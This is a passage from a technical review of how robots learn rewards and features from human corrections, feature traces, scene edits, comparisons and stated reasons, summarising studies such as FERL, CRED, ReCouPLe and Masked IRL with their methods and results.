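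The person teaches the feature with feature traces, each time moving the arm from a state where the feature is strongly present to one where it is absent. For closeness to a laptop, they would start with the gripper above the laptop and move it outwards until they were comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. They never have to put a number on the feature, because the robot learns from the order of the states along the trace.

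A neural network φ(s) learns to assign a feature value to each state s. The network's values imply a probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′:

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The training loss has two parts:

L = −Σ log P(s > s′) − c Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

The first sum runs over all pairs from the same trace in which s came before s′. It is small when the feature value falls steadily along each trace. The first sum alone would let one trace fall from 10 to 9 and another from 3 to 0, so the second sum runs over pairs of starting states and pairs of end states from different traces. It is smallest when both states in a pair have the same value. The constant c, one half in the 2020 paper, weights the second sum. If a trace has to start or end partway, the person can give a rough rating for that point.

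A few traces provide a lot of training data. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces would give 7,410, plus 90 pairs of starts and ends.

The full procedure, known as FERL, puts this between the confidence test and the usual update:

1. When the person pushes, estimate β. If it is above a chosen threshold, skip to step 4.
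2. Otherwise, ask the person for several feature traces and train the network on them.
3. Add the new feature to the list with a weight of zero.
4. Compute the feature difference of the original push, including any new feature, and update the weights.
5. Plan a new path and continue.

The robot still sets the new feature's weight from the push it could not explain. The researchers use the one-at-a-time rule in step 4 and assume that, after a round of teaching, the new feature is the one that changed most. They also assume the person knows what they were trying to correct, because they have just corrected it.

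An expert first taught a real robot arm six features, including distance to the table, closeness to a laptop and a cup's orientation. The researchers tested each on 10,000 arm positions, many far from any trace. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The most complex feature penalised collisions with two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. Its learned version had only the right general shape.

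Spurious correlations also caused trouble here. The network's raw input included the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the gripper. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in the traces. They therefore used only one kind of input for each feature, which meant someone had to know beforehand whether the missing feature concerned position or orientation.

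They then compared FERL with a network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the task. In each of three tasks, the robot already had one feature that mattered and one that didn't, but lacked another that mattered. FERL's reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data tested, although the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. It also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

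Because of the pandemic, the study with ordinary users took place in simulation. Twelve people each gave ten traces for each of three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. The features learned from their traces were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than those the other method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But an expert also supplied the corrections that set FERL's weights.

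These results are better evidence about teaching than about the procedure as a whole. The researchers chose which feature was missing and told participants what to teach, whereas someone at home would have to work out what had bothered them and how to show it with the robot's arm. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people could do this for something as abstract as comfort. All 12 participants had technical backgrounds. In a journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues tried teaching every feature from scratch. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

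Traces can separate some features that corrections can't. If the laptop is at the table edge, a person can start above it and move the arm along the edge, so that only the distance to the laptop changes. This fails when two objects stand side by side, as Ngui and colleagues found with their cup and laptop. They propose environment traces, which vary the scene instead.

### Features that fail when objects move

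Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing or that the robot learned an existing one incorrectly. A network trained to avoid a laptop may instead have learned to avoid the place where the laptop stood. When somebody moves the laptop and then pushes the arm away from it, no feature value on the list changes, so the robot asks to be taught a feature it already has. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the list would then keep growing, which could itself lead to spurious correlations.

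Their method checks whether the push would have made sense if the laptop had stayed in its old place:

1. Measure how far the laptop has moved since training, and call this shift Δ.
2. Move both the planned path and the corrected path by Δ, so that they pass the laptop's old position just as they really passed the new one.
3. For each feature, find the smallest push that would have changed the feature in the same way on the shifted paths.
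4. Compare this with the actual push to get a new confidence for that feature.
5. If the new confidence is high, attach the feature to the laptop, so that it moves when the laptop does. If it is low for every feature, conclude that one is missing and ask the person to teach it.

They demonstrate this on a simulated arm with one feature for a laptop and another for a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero on the planned path and on the corrected one. No push was needed to produce those values, so all of the person's effort looked wasted. After the laptop feature was shifted, its value fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The laptop feature now fully explained the push, so the robot moved that feature to the new position.

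A correction could also resolve an ambiguity left over from training. If a vase always stood on top of the laptop during training, the data can't show whether people were avoiding the vase or the laptop. Once the two objects are apart, a push near one of them is evidence that the feature concerns that object.

The method relies on the person correcting one feature at a time. In its basic form the robot must also know which object moved, though it could try several possibilities. Designers have to tune the threshold for high confidence beforehand. So far the evidence is a worked example with two objects, without a measured success rate. Lourenço and colleagues also leave open how to tell when the robot has learned a feature wrongly from too little data, or when its low confidence comes from a wrong model of the person.

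### People with false beliefs

A correction can also mislead a robot that has the right features if the person is mistaken about the world. For example, someone might think a coffee cup is open when it has a tight lid, and push the robot's arm away from a laptop. The laptop feature explains the push perfectly, and the robot's confidence is high. The robot then learns to take a longer route, which the person wouldn't want if they knew about the lid.

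Most reward learning methods assume that the person and the robot agree on the dynamics, or what will happen after each action. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested how much people's feedback depends on their beliefs about the dynamics. In their experiment, 211 people helped plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The landscape looked either grassy or icy. Later, a randomly chosen half of the participants read that the ground was stable and the edges safe, while the others read that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal stayed the same, and participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the result.

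The belief greatly changes the best route. In the researchers' model of slippery ground, a person stepping on a tile beside a hole had a one-in-three chance of slipping in and losing 100 points. Ignoring discounting, each such step loses about 33 points on average, as much as 33 ordinary steps. A learner that assumes stable ground would find no benefit in a long detour, and might infer that the person prefers longer routes.

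Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip near an edge and then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that made the elf stop and replan. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely it matched routes that were best on slippery or stable ground.

| Effect of reading that the ground was safe | Grassy landscape | Icy landscape |
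|---|---|---|
| On the rated risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| On feedback, through the rated risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| On feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and negative values in the lower two rows mean that the feedback was better suited to stable ground. The change in rated risk accounts for a little over half of the total effect on feedback in the grassy landscape and about a third in the icy one. The pattern did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing corrections with comparisons would probably not solve the problem.

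The remaining effect may partly reflect people following what they took to be a hint, although the researchers described the ground and did not tell people which route to choose. They randomised the text, not the beliefs, so the split between the two lower rows is less certain than the overall effect. The false belief was blunt and the world was a simple grid. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a learner on the feedback, so they measured the cause of the problem but not the resulting error in the reward.

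Shaheen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Gong and Zhang in which a learner infers the person's beliefs along with the reward. Gong and Zhang found that a learner that ignores false beliefs can infer the opposite of what the person wants. But Shaheen and colleagues note that it's often impossible to tell from feedback alone whether an odd choice comes from a false belief or an unusual preference. Watching the robot might correct some false beliefs, but a cautious person may never let it try the action that would disprove them.

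### Checking a claim before obeying it

If the correction contains a factual claim, the robot may be able to check it. A person who says "the saltshaker is in the cabinet" could be wrong, and the robot can look. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, built an agent called GAVA that can accept such a correction, reject it, inspect the place or ask the speaker. If it has already seen evidence that settles the claim, it accepts or rejects it straight away. Otherwise, it compares the expected cost of each response, where π is the probability that the claim is true:

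| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim |
| Reject | π × cost of rejecting a true claim |
| Inspect | Cost of looking, if looking will settle the claim |
| Ask | Cost of asking, plus the expected cost of an unclear or wrong answer |

In one example, a simulated user says that a saltshaker is in a particular cabinet. With π at 0.5 and both kinds of mistake costing 1, accepting and rejecting each have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking costs 0.25 and looking costs 0.10, so the agent goes to the cabinet. It can't check the claim while the door is closed, so it opens the door, finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. A missing object counts as evidence only about a place the agent has fully inspected, and the saltshaker could still be anywhere else.

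Cheng and colleagues tested this in a text-based simulation of household tasks. At 162 points early in a task, they gave the agent a true correction about an object's location and a matching false one, each in three wordings. Accepting every correction was right half the time, and accepting only those the agent could physically carry out did no better, because both places were always reachable. GAVA judged every claim correctly, but so did an agent that always looked, since inspection in this simulation gives complete and accurate information.

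The more informative tests concern the effort of checking. In these, simulated speakers sometimes gave unclear or wrong answers, and the agent could estimate π from how often objects had appeared in each place in the training data. In a planned repeat with 308 scenarios, using this estimate instead of setting π to 0.5 saved about 0.6 units of actions and dialogue per scenario, where one action counts as one unit. The agent made four wrong decisions, compared with 32 for an agent that used the same estimates but never looked or asked. The overall difference between it and an agent that could ask but not look was too uncertain to show an advantage for looking.

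All of the agents completed every task, so the false corrections wasted time but did no lasting damage. Cheng and colleagues used no human participants, and their false claims may not resemble the mistakes people make. The claims were also simple statements about where an object was. A robot with a camera could also check whether a coffee cup has a lid, but even if the lid is on, it would still have to find out whether the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop.

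## Changing the scene to separate features that move together

If two features always change together, the learner needs a case in which one changes while the other stays the same or changes the opposite way. Suppose somebody moves the laptop from the table edge to the far side of the table, so that a drag now takes the cup 0.3 further from the laptop and 0.3 closer to the edge. With β at 5, a person who cares only about the laptop would make this correction with probability 0.82, and a person who cares only about the edge would make it with probability 0.18. On average, the learner needs about three such choices to favour the right explanation by twenty to one, compared with about 145 when each drag raised both distances by similar amounts.

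*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives this principle a formal basis. Some rewards differ only in their units or by a constant, and a learner doesn't need to tell them apart because they produce the same behaviour everywhere. Others fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and they show that a learner can remove it by choosing the right environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls shows that y has some value. In another maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows how the two values compare.

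One algorithm for inferring what an agent values assumes that the learner can build any environment. It first finds the states the agent values most and least by offering choices between pairs of states, halving the candidates each time. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the value of that state. One environment can test many states at once, so about 20 environments are enough to measure 100 states to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real scenes allow far less control, and people are less consistent than the optimal agent assumed in the proof. But using only one environment can leave large errors. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the best square had a value of 10, even the most informative single maze left an error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated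 square.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea to demonstrations, with the learner choosing the environments in which the expert acts. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to comparisons between two robot paths. The robot rearranges the objects in a simulated scene before asking which path a person prefers. For each candidate arrangement, it samples several sets of weights that are still plausible, plans the best path for each set, and finds the pair of paths whose comparison would be most informative. It searches for the arrangement where this comparison is most informative.

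One task was to carry coffee across a table cluttered with fruit, a laptop, a phone and other objects. With simulated users, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.98. Without the scene changes, the method learned more slowly or ended up less accurate. In a study where 25 people answered six questions per task, the median correlation on the table task was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for a method that showed ready-made paths in random scenes and 0.51 for one that kept the scene fixed. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, so the study gives better support for changing the scene than for choosing each change carefully. Tung and colleagues had also told participants which objects to protect.

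### Moving the object instead of the arm

In an environment edit, as Ngui and colleagues define it, a person changes the scene while the robot replays the same motion, until that motion is acceptable. The arm's path length and posture stay the same, so neither can explain the edit. Ngui and colleagues built their system in extended reality, where a virtual robot can pass over a laptop without damaging it and a person can swap an empty cup for a full one.

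The system, FERRET, trains a network on these edits the same way FERL trains one on feature traces. Ngui and colleagues tried two kinds of network.

The relational model describes the scene with one list of numbers per object. The list contains the gripper's position relative to the object, its distance to the object's centre and outline, the object's type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. It also includes the attributes of anything the robot is carrying. A network g scores each list, and the model combines the scores into one feature value:

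φ = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(rₒ) / τ))

Here rₒ is the list for object o, the sum runs over all objects, and τ is 0.5. The expression in brackets is close to the highest score. For example, it is 2.01 if the laptop scores 2 and the cup scores 0. Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the result positive, and the model then scales the result to between 0 and 1.

The lists contain only relative positions, so moving the laptop 10 cm to the left changes the laptop's list in the same way as moving the gripper 10 cm to the right. But moving the gripper also changes the cup's list, and moving the laptop does not. An edit can therefore separate the features of two objects that stand side by side.

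The graph model derives such relations itself. It represents the scene as a network, with one node for the gripper, one for the centre of each object and eight for each object's corners. Links hold the relative position and distance between nodes. In each round, the model updates every node's description using the descriptions of its neighbours. It then computes the feature value from the gripper's final description. Because objects are also linked to each other, this model can represent an open cup standing next to a laptop, which the relational model can't. A variant called SoftGraph limits the influence of large or distant objects and uses one round instead of two.

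Every model had failed with robot traces in the scene with a cup beside the laptop. With environment traces that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one, but both graph models marked too wide an area to avoid, and FERL still failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The graph models did better on a task where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Their error was close to zero when the cup was closed. Since the researchers made the edits themselves, these results show what a model can learn from well-chosen edits but not whether people would make them.

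They also argue that only the moved object can explain an edit. This narrows the explanation to one object but leaves open which of its relations mattered. On a table with five objects, dragging the gripper changes its distance to all five. Moving one object also changes five distances, one to the gripper and four to the other objects, as well as the object's distance to the table edge. Someone who slides the laptop out of the robot's way may really have been worried about the full cup next to it.

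The relational model avoids this ambiguity only because it has no input for the distance between two objects. It would attribute the edit to the gripper's distance from the laptop even if the person had been thinking about the cup. The graph model can represent both explanations, so it has to be trained to distinguish them. Ngui and colleagues suggest that mixing in the positions of other objects makes the graph models less robust. This could explain why the graph models learned overly wide areas, but no experiment tested it.

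Using both a drag and an edit would give a clearer answer. Only the distance between the gripper and the laptop changes in both, so if either change satisfies the person, that distance is the most likely reason. The person could also slide the laptop along an arc around the cup, keeping the distance between the laptop and the cup constant.

People may also choose an edit for convenience, leaving a heavy or plugged-in object where it is. Others may change the scene so that the robot's behaviour no longer matters. In a survey for *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) asked 180 people whether they would put down a protective sheet to limit the mess a household robot makes, and 74% said they would. This suggests that many people are willing to change their surroundings for a robot, but the question was hypothetical and concerned one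 small change. The robot in that work doesn't learn from the sheet. A robot that tried to might conclude that the person doesn't mind it crossing the covered area, which would be true only while the sheet was there.

### Randomising the starting state

In imitation learning, the designer can often vary the scene by choosing where everything starts before the expert begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to find inputs that a policy should ignore. Unlike the searches of de Haan and colleagues, this method needs neither extra answers from the expert nor a way to score trial runs.

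In the earlier example of the driver and the brake light, suppose each recording starts with the pedestrian in a random position. That position affects both where the pedestrian appears in the first camera image and how the driver brakes over the next few moments, so the policy should keep the part of the image showing the pedestrian. The brake light in the first image shows only what the driver was doing beforehand, which doesn't depend on the random position, so the policy can ignore it. The comparison must use the first image because once the driver brakes for the pedestrian, the light also depends on the pedestrian's position.

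The full method has five steps:

1. Train a network on images of random behaviour to compress each image into a few numbers that vary as independently as possible.
2. Record the expert from random starting states, drawn from a distribution that covers every possible state.
3. For each of the numbers, look for a variable in the starting state that is statistically related both to that number in the first image and to an expert action within the first H steps.
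4. If no such variable exists, mask the number.
5. Train the policy on the masked images by ordinary behavioural cloning.

In symbols, the method keeps the number o if some state variable s satisfies

D(s₁, o₁) > γ and D(s₁, aₜ) > γ for some action a at a time t ≤ H

D is Hoeffding's measure of dependence, which is positive when two quantities are related. γ is a small threshold, included because the compressed numbers never separate perfectly.

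Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited recordings, this procedure almost surely never masks an input that influences the expert. The proof assumes that causal relationships are the same at every time step, and that the expert responds only to inputs that reflect the underlying state and does so within H steps. It also assumes that probabilities vary smoothly and that causal influences never cancel exactly, leaving no statistical relationship.

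They also prove that random starts find every correct mask that natural starts would find, and sometimes more. For example, recordings made in heavy traffic might often begin with a slow car and the brake light on. The car's speed would then be related to the light, so the method would wrongly keep the light. Drawing the speed at random breaks this link.

The guarantee covers keeping true causes, but not removing every spurious correlate. In the coffee example, the method wouldn't remove the arm's distance from the table edge. The arm's starting position affects both that distance and what the expert does next, so the distance passes both tests even if the expert cares only about the laptop. Putting the laptop in random places wouldn't change this, but it would still help, because the recordings would then include cases where the laptop and the edge were apart, and ordinary training could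 learn from those.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. As in the 2019 experiments, the images showed the expert's previous action, this time as a coloured square or a moving dot in the corner. The experts were control programs, which provided 1,000 recordings for the pole task and 2,000 for the reaching task. On the pole task, the method masked only the number that represented the square. On both tasks, the masked policy did much better than plain cloning and almost as well as a policy for which the researchers had covered the corner by hand. They attribute the remaining gap on the reaching task to numbers that mixed the dot with useful information.

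The simulation also made the test easier. The first step has no previous action, so the researchers filled the square or dot with a random value, which guaranteed that it was unrelated to the starting state. A real driver might have braked for the pedestrian before the recording began. The brake light would then depend on the pedestrian's position even in the first image, and the method would keep the light.

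*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the method as one of several heuristic or environment-specific solutions. That seems fair on the evidence so far, since the theorems are general but the experiments cover two small tasks. Other researchers have tried to work without separated inputs. Causal-ACT, from *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), learns which parts of an observation to use while it trains the policy. It outperformed domain randomisation, which varies the scene at random during training. But it turns each image into 153,600 numbers, too many for it to try every subset.

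### Showing the person an altered scene

A system can also wait until the robot fails, then look for a change to the scene that would have let it succeed. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when asked for a glass one. The owner may not be able to tell whether the glass, the table or the mug's location caused the crash. The system shows the owner a counterfactual demonstration, in which the robot succeeds in the same scene with a ceramic mug. The owner can then say whether the material should matter.

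The procedure begins with the failure:

1. Ask the person for one demonstration of what the robot should have done.
2. Search for the smallest change to the scene that would make the existing policy act like the demonstration.
3. Show the person the failure and the altered scene, and ask whether the changed property is irrelevant to the task.
4. If it is, copy the demonstration with every possible value of that property, such as every colour, and train the policy further on the copies.
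5. If the property matters, train on the original demonstration alone.

Step 2 minimises the number of changed properties under the condition that

|aₜ′ − aₜ| < ε at every step t

where aₜ is the action in the demonstration and aₜ′ is the policy's action in the altered scene. The search finds out what the robot was relying on, but only the person can say whether the robot should rely on it. One owner may want any mug, while another may think of the glass one as a cup and want the robot to leave it alone.

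In a pilot study, five people tried to list the relevant properties of a simulated task without seeing any altered scenes. None did better than chance. Two included too many properties because they were unsure what would affect the robot. The other three left some out because they couldn't picture how else the scene might look. If the task was to put an object on a blue pan, for example, a person might choose the colour but forget that the target could be something other than a pan.

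In the main study, 20 people considered 12 failures each, in two simple grid-like worlds and a simulated robot arm task. People who saw the counterfactual demonstrations were significantly better at identifying what had changed in all three settings. The improvement was largest on the arm task, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours. When the changed property mattered to the task, people correctly said so 79% of the time. Peng and colleagues call this a comparison between groups, but they describe the same people answering first from the failure alone and again after seeing the altered scene, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

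More accurate answers also made further training more efficient. However, this part of the experiment used the rates at which people had answered correctly, rather than having each person teach a robot from start to finish. A program supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers told participants what the task required. The method needs a list of properties that might matter and an image editor that can change them. The method tried every value in turn, which would be slow in a cluttered room. It could edit colours, shapes and extra objects but not locations, so in this form it could remove the laptop from the table but not move it elsewhere.

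*ACTER* (2024), a study of a related method, found no such benefit. The method explains a simulated car's crashes by showing what the car could have done differently. Thirty people saw these alternative actions, while 30 others saw only which action had been at fault. When both groups then looked at new crashes without explanations, they identified the action at fault about equally often, in 42.6% and 42.2% of cases, and corrected it in 17.0% and 18.5%. But those who had seen the alternatives felt significantly more confident that they understood the car. The two studies measured different things, since participants in Peng's study had an explanation for the failure they were judging, while those in *ACTER* had to apply what they had learned to new failures. So a person may correctly answer a question about one altered scene without understanding what the robot will do in the next.

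Misplaced confidence would be particularly harmful if it led someone to call a relevant property irrelevant. In about a fifth of the cases where a property mattered, people either called it irrelevant or failed to recognise that it mattered. If someone says that the laptop's presence is irrelevant, the system will train on copies of the same motion with and without the laptop, and the robot will learn to carry coffee over the laptop.

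## Stated reasons and instructions as evidence of what mattered

Moving the laptop lets a learner tell whether the correction was about the laptop or the table edge, but the person could also just say why they made the correction. A choice between two behaviours carries at most one bit of information, and if two features favour the same behaviour, the choice doesn't show which of them mattered. Naming the feature that mattered carries four bits if there are 16 equally likely candidates.

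Suppose people who say "because of the laptop" are right nine times out of ten, and otherwise cared about the table edge. One such statement favours the laptop by nine to one, and two favour it by 81 to one if their errors are independent. By comparison, drags that changed both distances by similar amounts took about 145 repetitions to reach twenty to one. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the evidence on how well people know their own reasons is mixed.

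### How comparisons mislead a learner

Policies that copy an expert can rely on a correlate such as the brake light, and rewards learned from comparisons can fail in a similar way. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) first studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks: an arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons labelled using a known true reward, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise the learned reward.

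| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards also scored the failing policies above the good ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not the reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and a spinning arm moves far faster than anything in that data. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from the front in nearly all the recordings. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance to the mouth, so it scored a position behind the person's head even higher than the mouth itself.

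In the reaching task, joint angles and velocities did not affect the true reward, and removing them from the input greatly improved the policy. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the error there concerned a feature that did matter. A person who said "the spoon was closer to the mouth" would have named the right feature without correcting the mistake about its sign.

Noisy answers made the problem worse but no easier to detect. Tien and colleagues simulated people who chose somewhat at random, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both behaviours were poor, or occasionally gave the wrong answer. The reward models' accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse, and some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

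Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that accuracy was also a poor warning sign of wrong labels in reward models for text. Flipping 10% of the preference labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers had halved by the time 16% of the labels were wrong in a small model, and 33% in a larger one. When half of the labels were flipped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet longer answers tended to get higher scores.

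Hiding a relevant feature hurt performance most in the feeding task. The learned policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe both the food and the spoon, but only 4.0% of the time when the food was hidden from the reward model. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so only the reward model needed the food as an input.

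More comparisons can help if some separate the correlate from the cause. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study this confusion in fixed sets of recordings. In three, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Most good recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success. Some learned rewards encouraged the agent to keep the water calm instead of reaching the goal.

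The IMPEC method ranks the most informative recordings and derives further comparisons from the ranking. If A is better than B and B better than C, it adds the comparison between A and C without asking. In 25 repeated runs, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.08). In one of the grid worlds, the ordinary method needed about ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC. But the data in these worlds included agents that stopped somewhere other than the goal. If a laptop is fixed at the table edge, no ranking of the recorded paths would help.

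### Asking which features mattered

The simplest way to get a reason is to ask for it along with the choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, show a person two mushrooms and ask which is better overall, which has the better colour, which has the better shape, and so on. The person also describes what was important to the decision. The learner trains on both kinds of comparison:

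L = (1 − w) L_choice + w L_feature

Each loss is small when the noisily rational model gives the person's answers a high probability. L_choice covers the overall choices, and L_feature applies the same model to each feature separately. w sets the balance between the two losses, and 0.5 worked best.

The learner then treats any feature the person did not mention as irrelevant to that choice. It makes new training pairs by swapping the values of unmentioned features between the two mushrooms while keeping the person's answer. If the mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions only one, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five, so one answer yields 32 training pairs, including the original.

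In the coffee scene, suppose a person prefers a path that stays 0.5 from both the laptop and the edge to one that stays 0.2 from both, and says it is because of the laptop. Swapping the two paths' edge distances gives a new pair, in which the preferred path is 0.5 from the laptop and 0.2 from the edge, and the rejected path is 0.2 from the laptop and 0.5 from the edge. Someone who cares only about the laptop gains 0.3 from the preferred path, while someone who cares only about the edge loses 0.3. The learner gets the same evidence it would if somebody moved the laptop to the far side of the table. But nobody chose between the paths in the new pair, so this evidence is only as reliable as the stated reason.

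Peng, Sun and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers about mushrooms with six features. It needed fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with descriptions people had written, such as wanting the longest stop and the fewest stops. GPT-4 converted these descriptions into lists of relevant features.

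The researchers then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who compared features one by one took longer and were more frustrated than those who made only overall choices. Those who compared features and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration. The researchers suggest that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature. However, the people who wrote descriptions had to give that feedback too, so chance differences between such small groups may explain part of the result. Participants also used a tastiness formula the researchers gave them, so the study shows that people can report the features in a stated rule, but not that they know which features drive their own choices.

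### Turning a reason into a direction

Swapping values requires a list of features, which a network trained on raw states or images doesn't have. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that instead uses the rationale (a short statement of why one behaviour is better) to pick out a direction in the network's internal representation.

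An existing language model turns the task description into a list of numbers t and the rationale into a list q of the same length. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a third list v. The reward is R = v·t. ReCouPLe splits v into a part along the rationale and a part at right angles to it:

v∥ = (v·q / ‖q‖²) q

v⊥ = v − v∥

The reward splits in the same way, into R∥ = v∥·t and R⊥ = v⊥·t. Suppose q is (1, 0), t is (0.8, 0.6), the rejected trajectory has v = (0.2, 0.2) and the preferred one has v = (0.5, 0.5). The preferred trajectory's total reward is higher by 0.42, of which 0.24 lies along the rationale and 0.18 is orthogonal to it. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't favour either part as the explanation for the choice. ReCouPLe trains the network so that the part along the rationale explains it.

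Let d∥ and d⊥ be the differences in R∥ and R⊥ between the preferred trajectory and the rejected one. The main loss applies the noisily rational model to the part along the rationale only:

L_reason = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−d∥))]

A second loss restricts the other part, and it comes in two variants. ReCouPLe-EC, for equality constraint, pushes the difference in R⊥ towards zero:

L_EC = d⊥²

ReCouPLe-IC, for inequality constraint, only encourages d∥ to be larger than d⊥. It also keeps the ordinary comparison loss on the total reward:

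L_IC = −log [exp(d∥) / (exp(d∥) + exp(d⊥))] − log [1 / (1 + exp(−d∥ − d⊥))]

Both variants add a penalty when R∥ makes up more than a chosen fraction of the reward's total size. Without this penalty, the network could represent everything it has learned, including the correlates, along the rationale.

The main experiment used a simulated robot arm and two cubes of different sizes and colours. The robot was supposed to handle the larger cube. In training, that cube was always red in the Pick task and always blue in the Place task. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, and the rationale for every one was that the cube was larger. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model preferred the correct trajectory.

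| Method | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one task | 0.540 | 0.830 |
| Choices only, both tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Rationale as an extra training target | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.940 |

With the original colours, every method scored at least 0.94. The method in the third row, adapted from pragmatic feature preferences, trains the network to predict the choice from the direction of the rationale but doesn't restrict the rest. It hardly improved on using choices alone. Removing the restriction from ReCouPLe-EC similarly lowered its average accuracy on swapped colours from 0.872 to 0.726. The rationale therefore seems to help mainly by limiting what else may explain the choice.

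The rationale probably couldn't have done this within a single task. A language model sets the rationale's direction, but the trajectory network can learn to encode different features along it. If the larger cube were red in every recording, the network could encode redness there and still satisfy all the losses. Training on Place as well makes this harder, because the same rationale then goes with a blue cube. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues reported no results for ReCouPLe trained on one task, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on tasks with opposite correlations.

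ReCouPLe-EC reached 0.783 on the colour-swapped Pick task when 75% of the comparisons had no rationale. The fairest baseline, choices alone on both tasks, scored 0.600. Using sixteen wordings of the rationale raised accuracy from 0.820 to 0.867, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it to 0.913. With camera images as input, the model trained on Pick alone scored only 0.167, so it followed the colour about five times out of six. ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.707 after training on two tasks and 0.960 after training on four.

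All of these tests took place in simulation, and a program wrote the rationales. In the cube tasks, each rationale was also true and gave the complete reason for the choice.

### Marking the parts of the state that matter

An instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" can also indicate which inputs the learner should ignore. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs instructions with demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a mug. The state is 19 numbers giving the position and rotation of the gripper and the positions of the laptop, the table and a person. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0).

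The simplest way to use these marks is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but one wrong mark would then hide something important. Masked IRL leaves the input alone and penalises the reward model for reacting to irrelevant numbers. It adds a random amount to one number at a time and measures how much the reward changes:

L_mask = Σ (1 − mⱼ) |R(s with number j altered) − R(s)|

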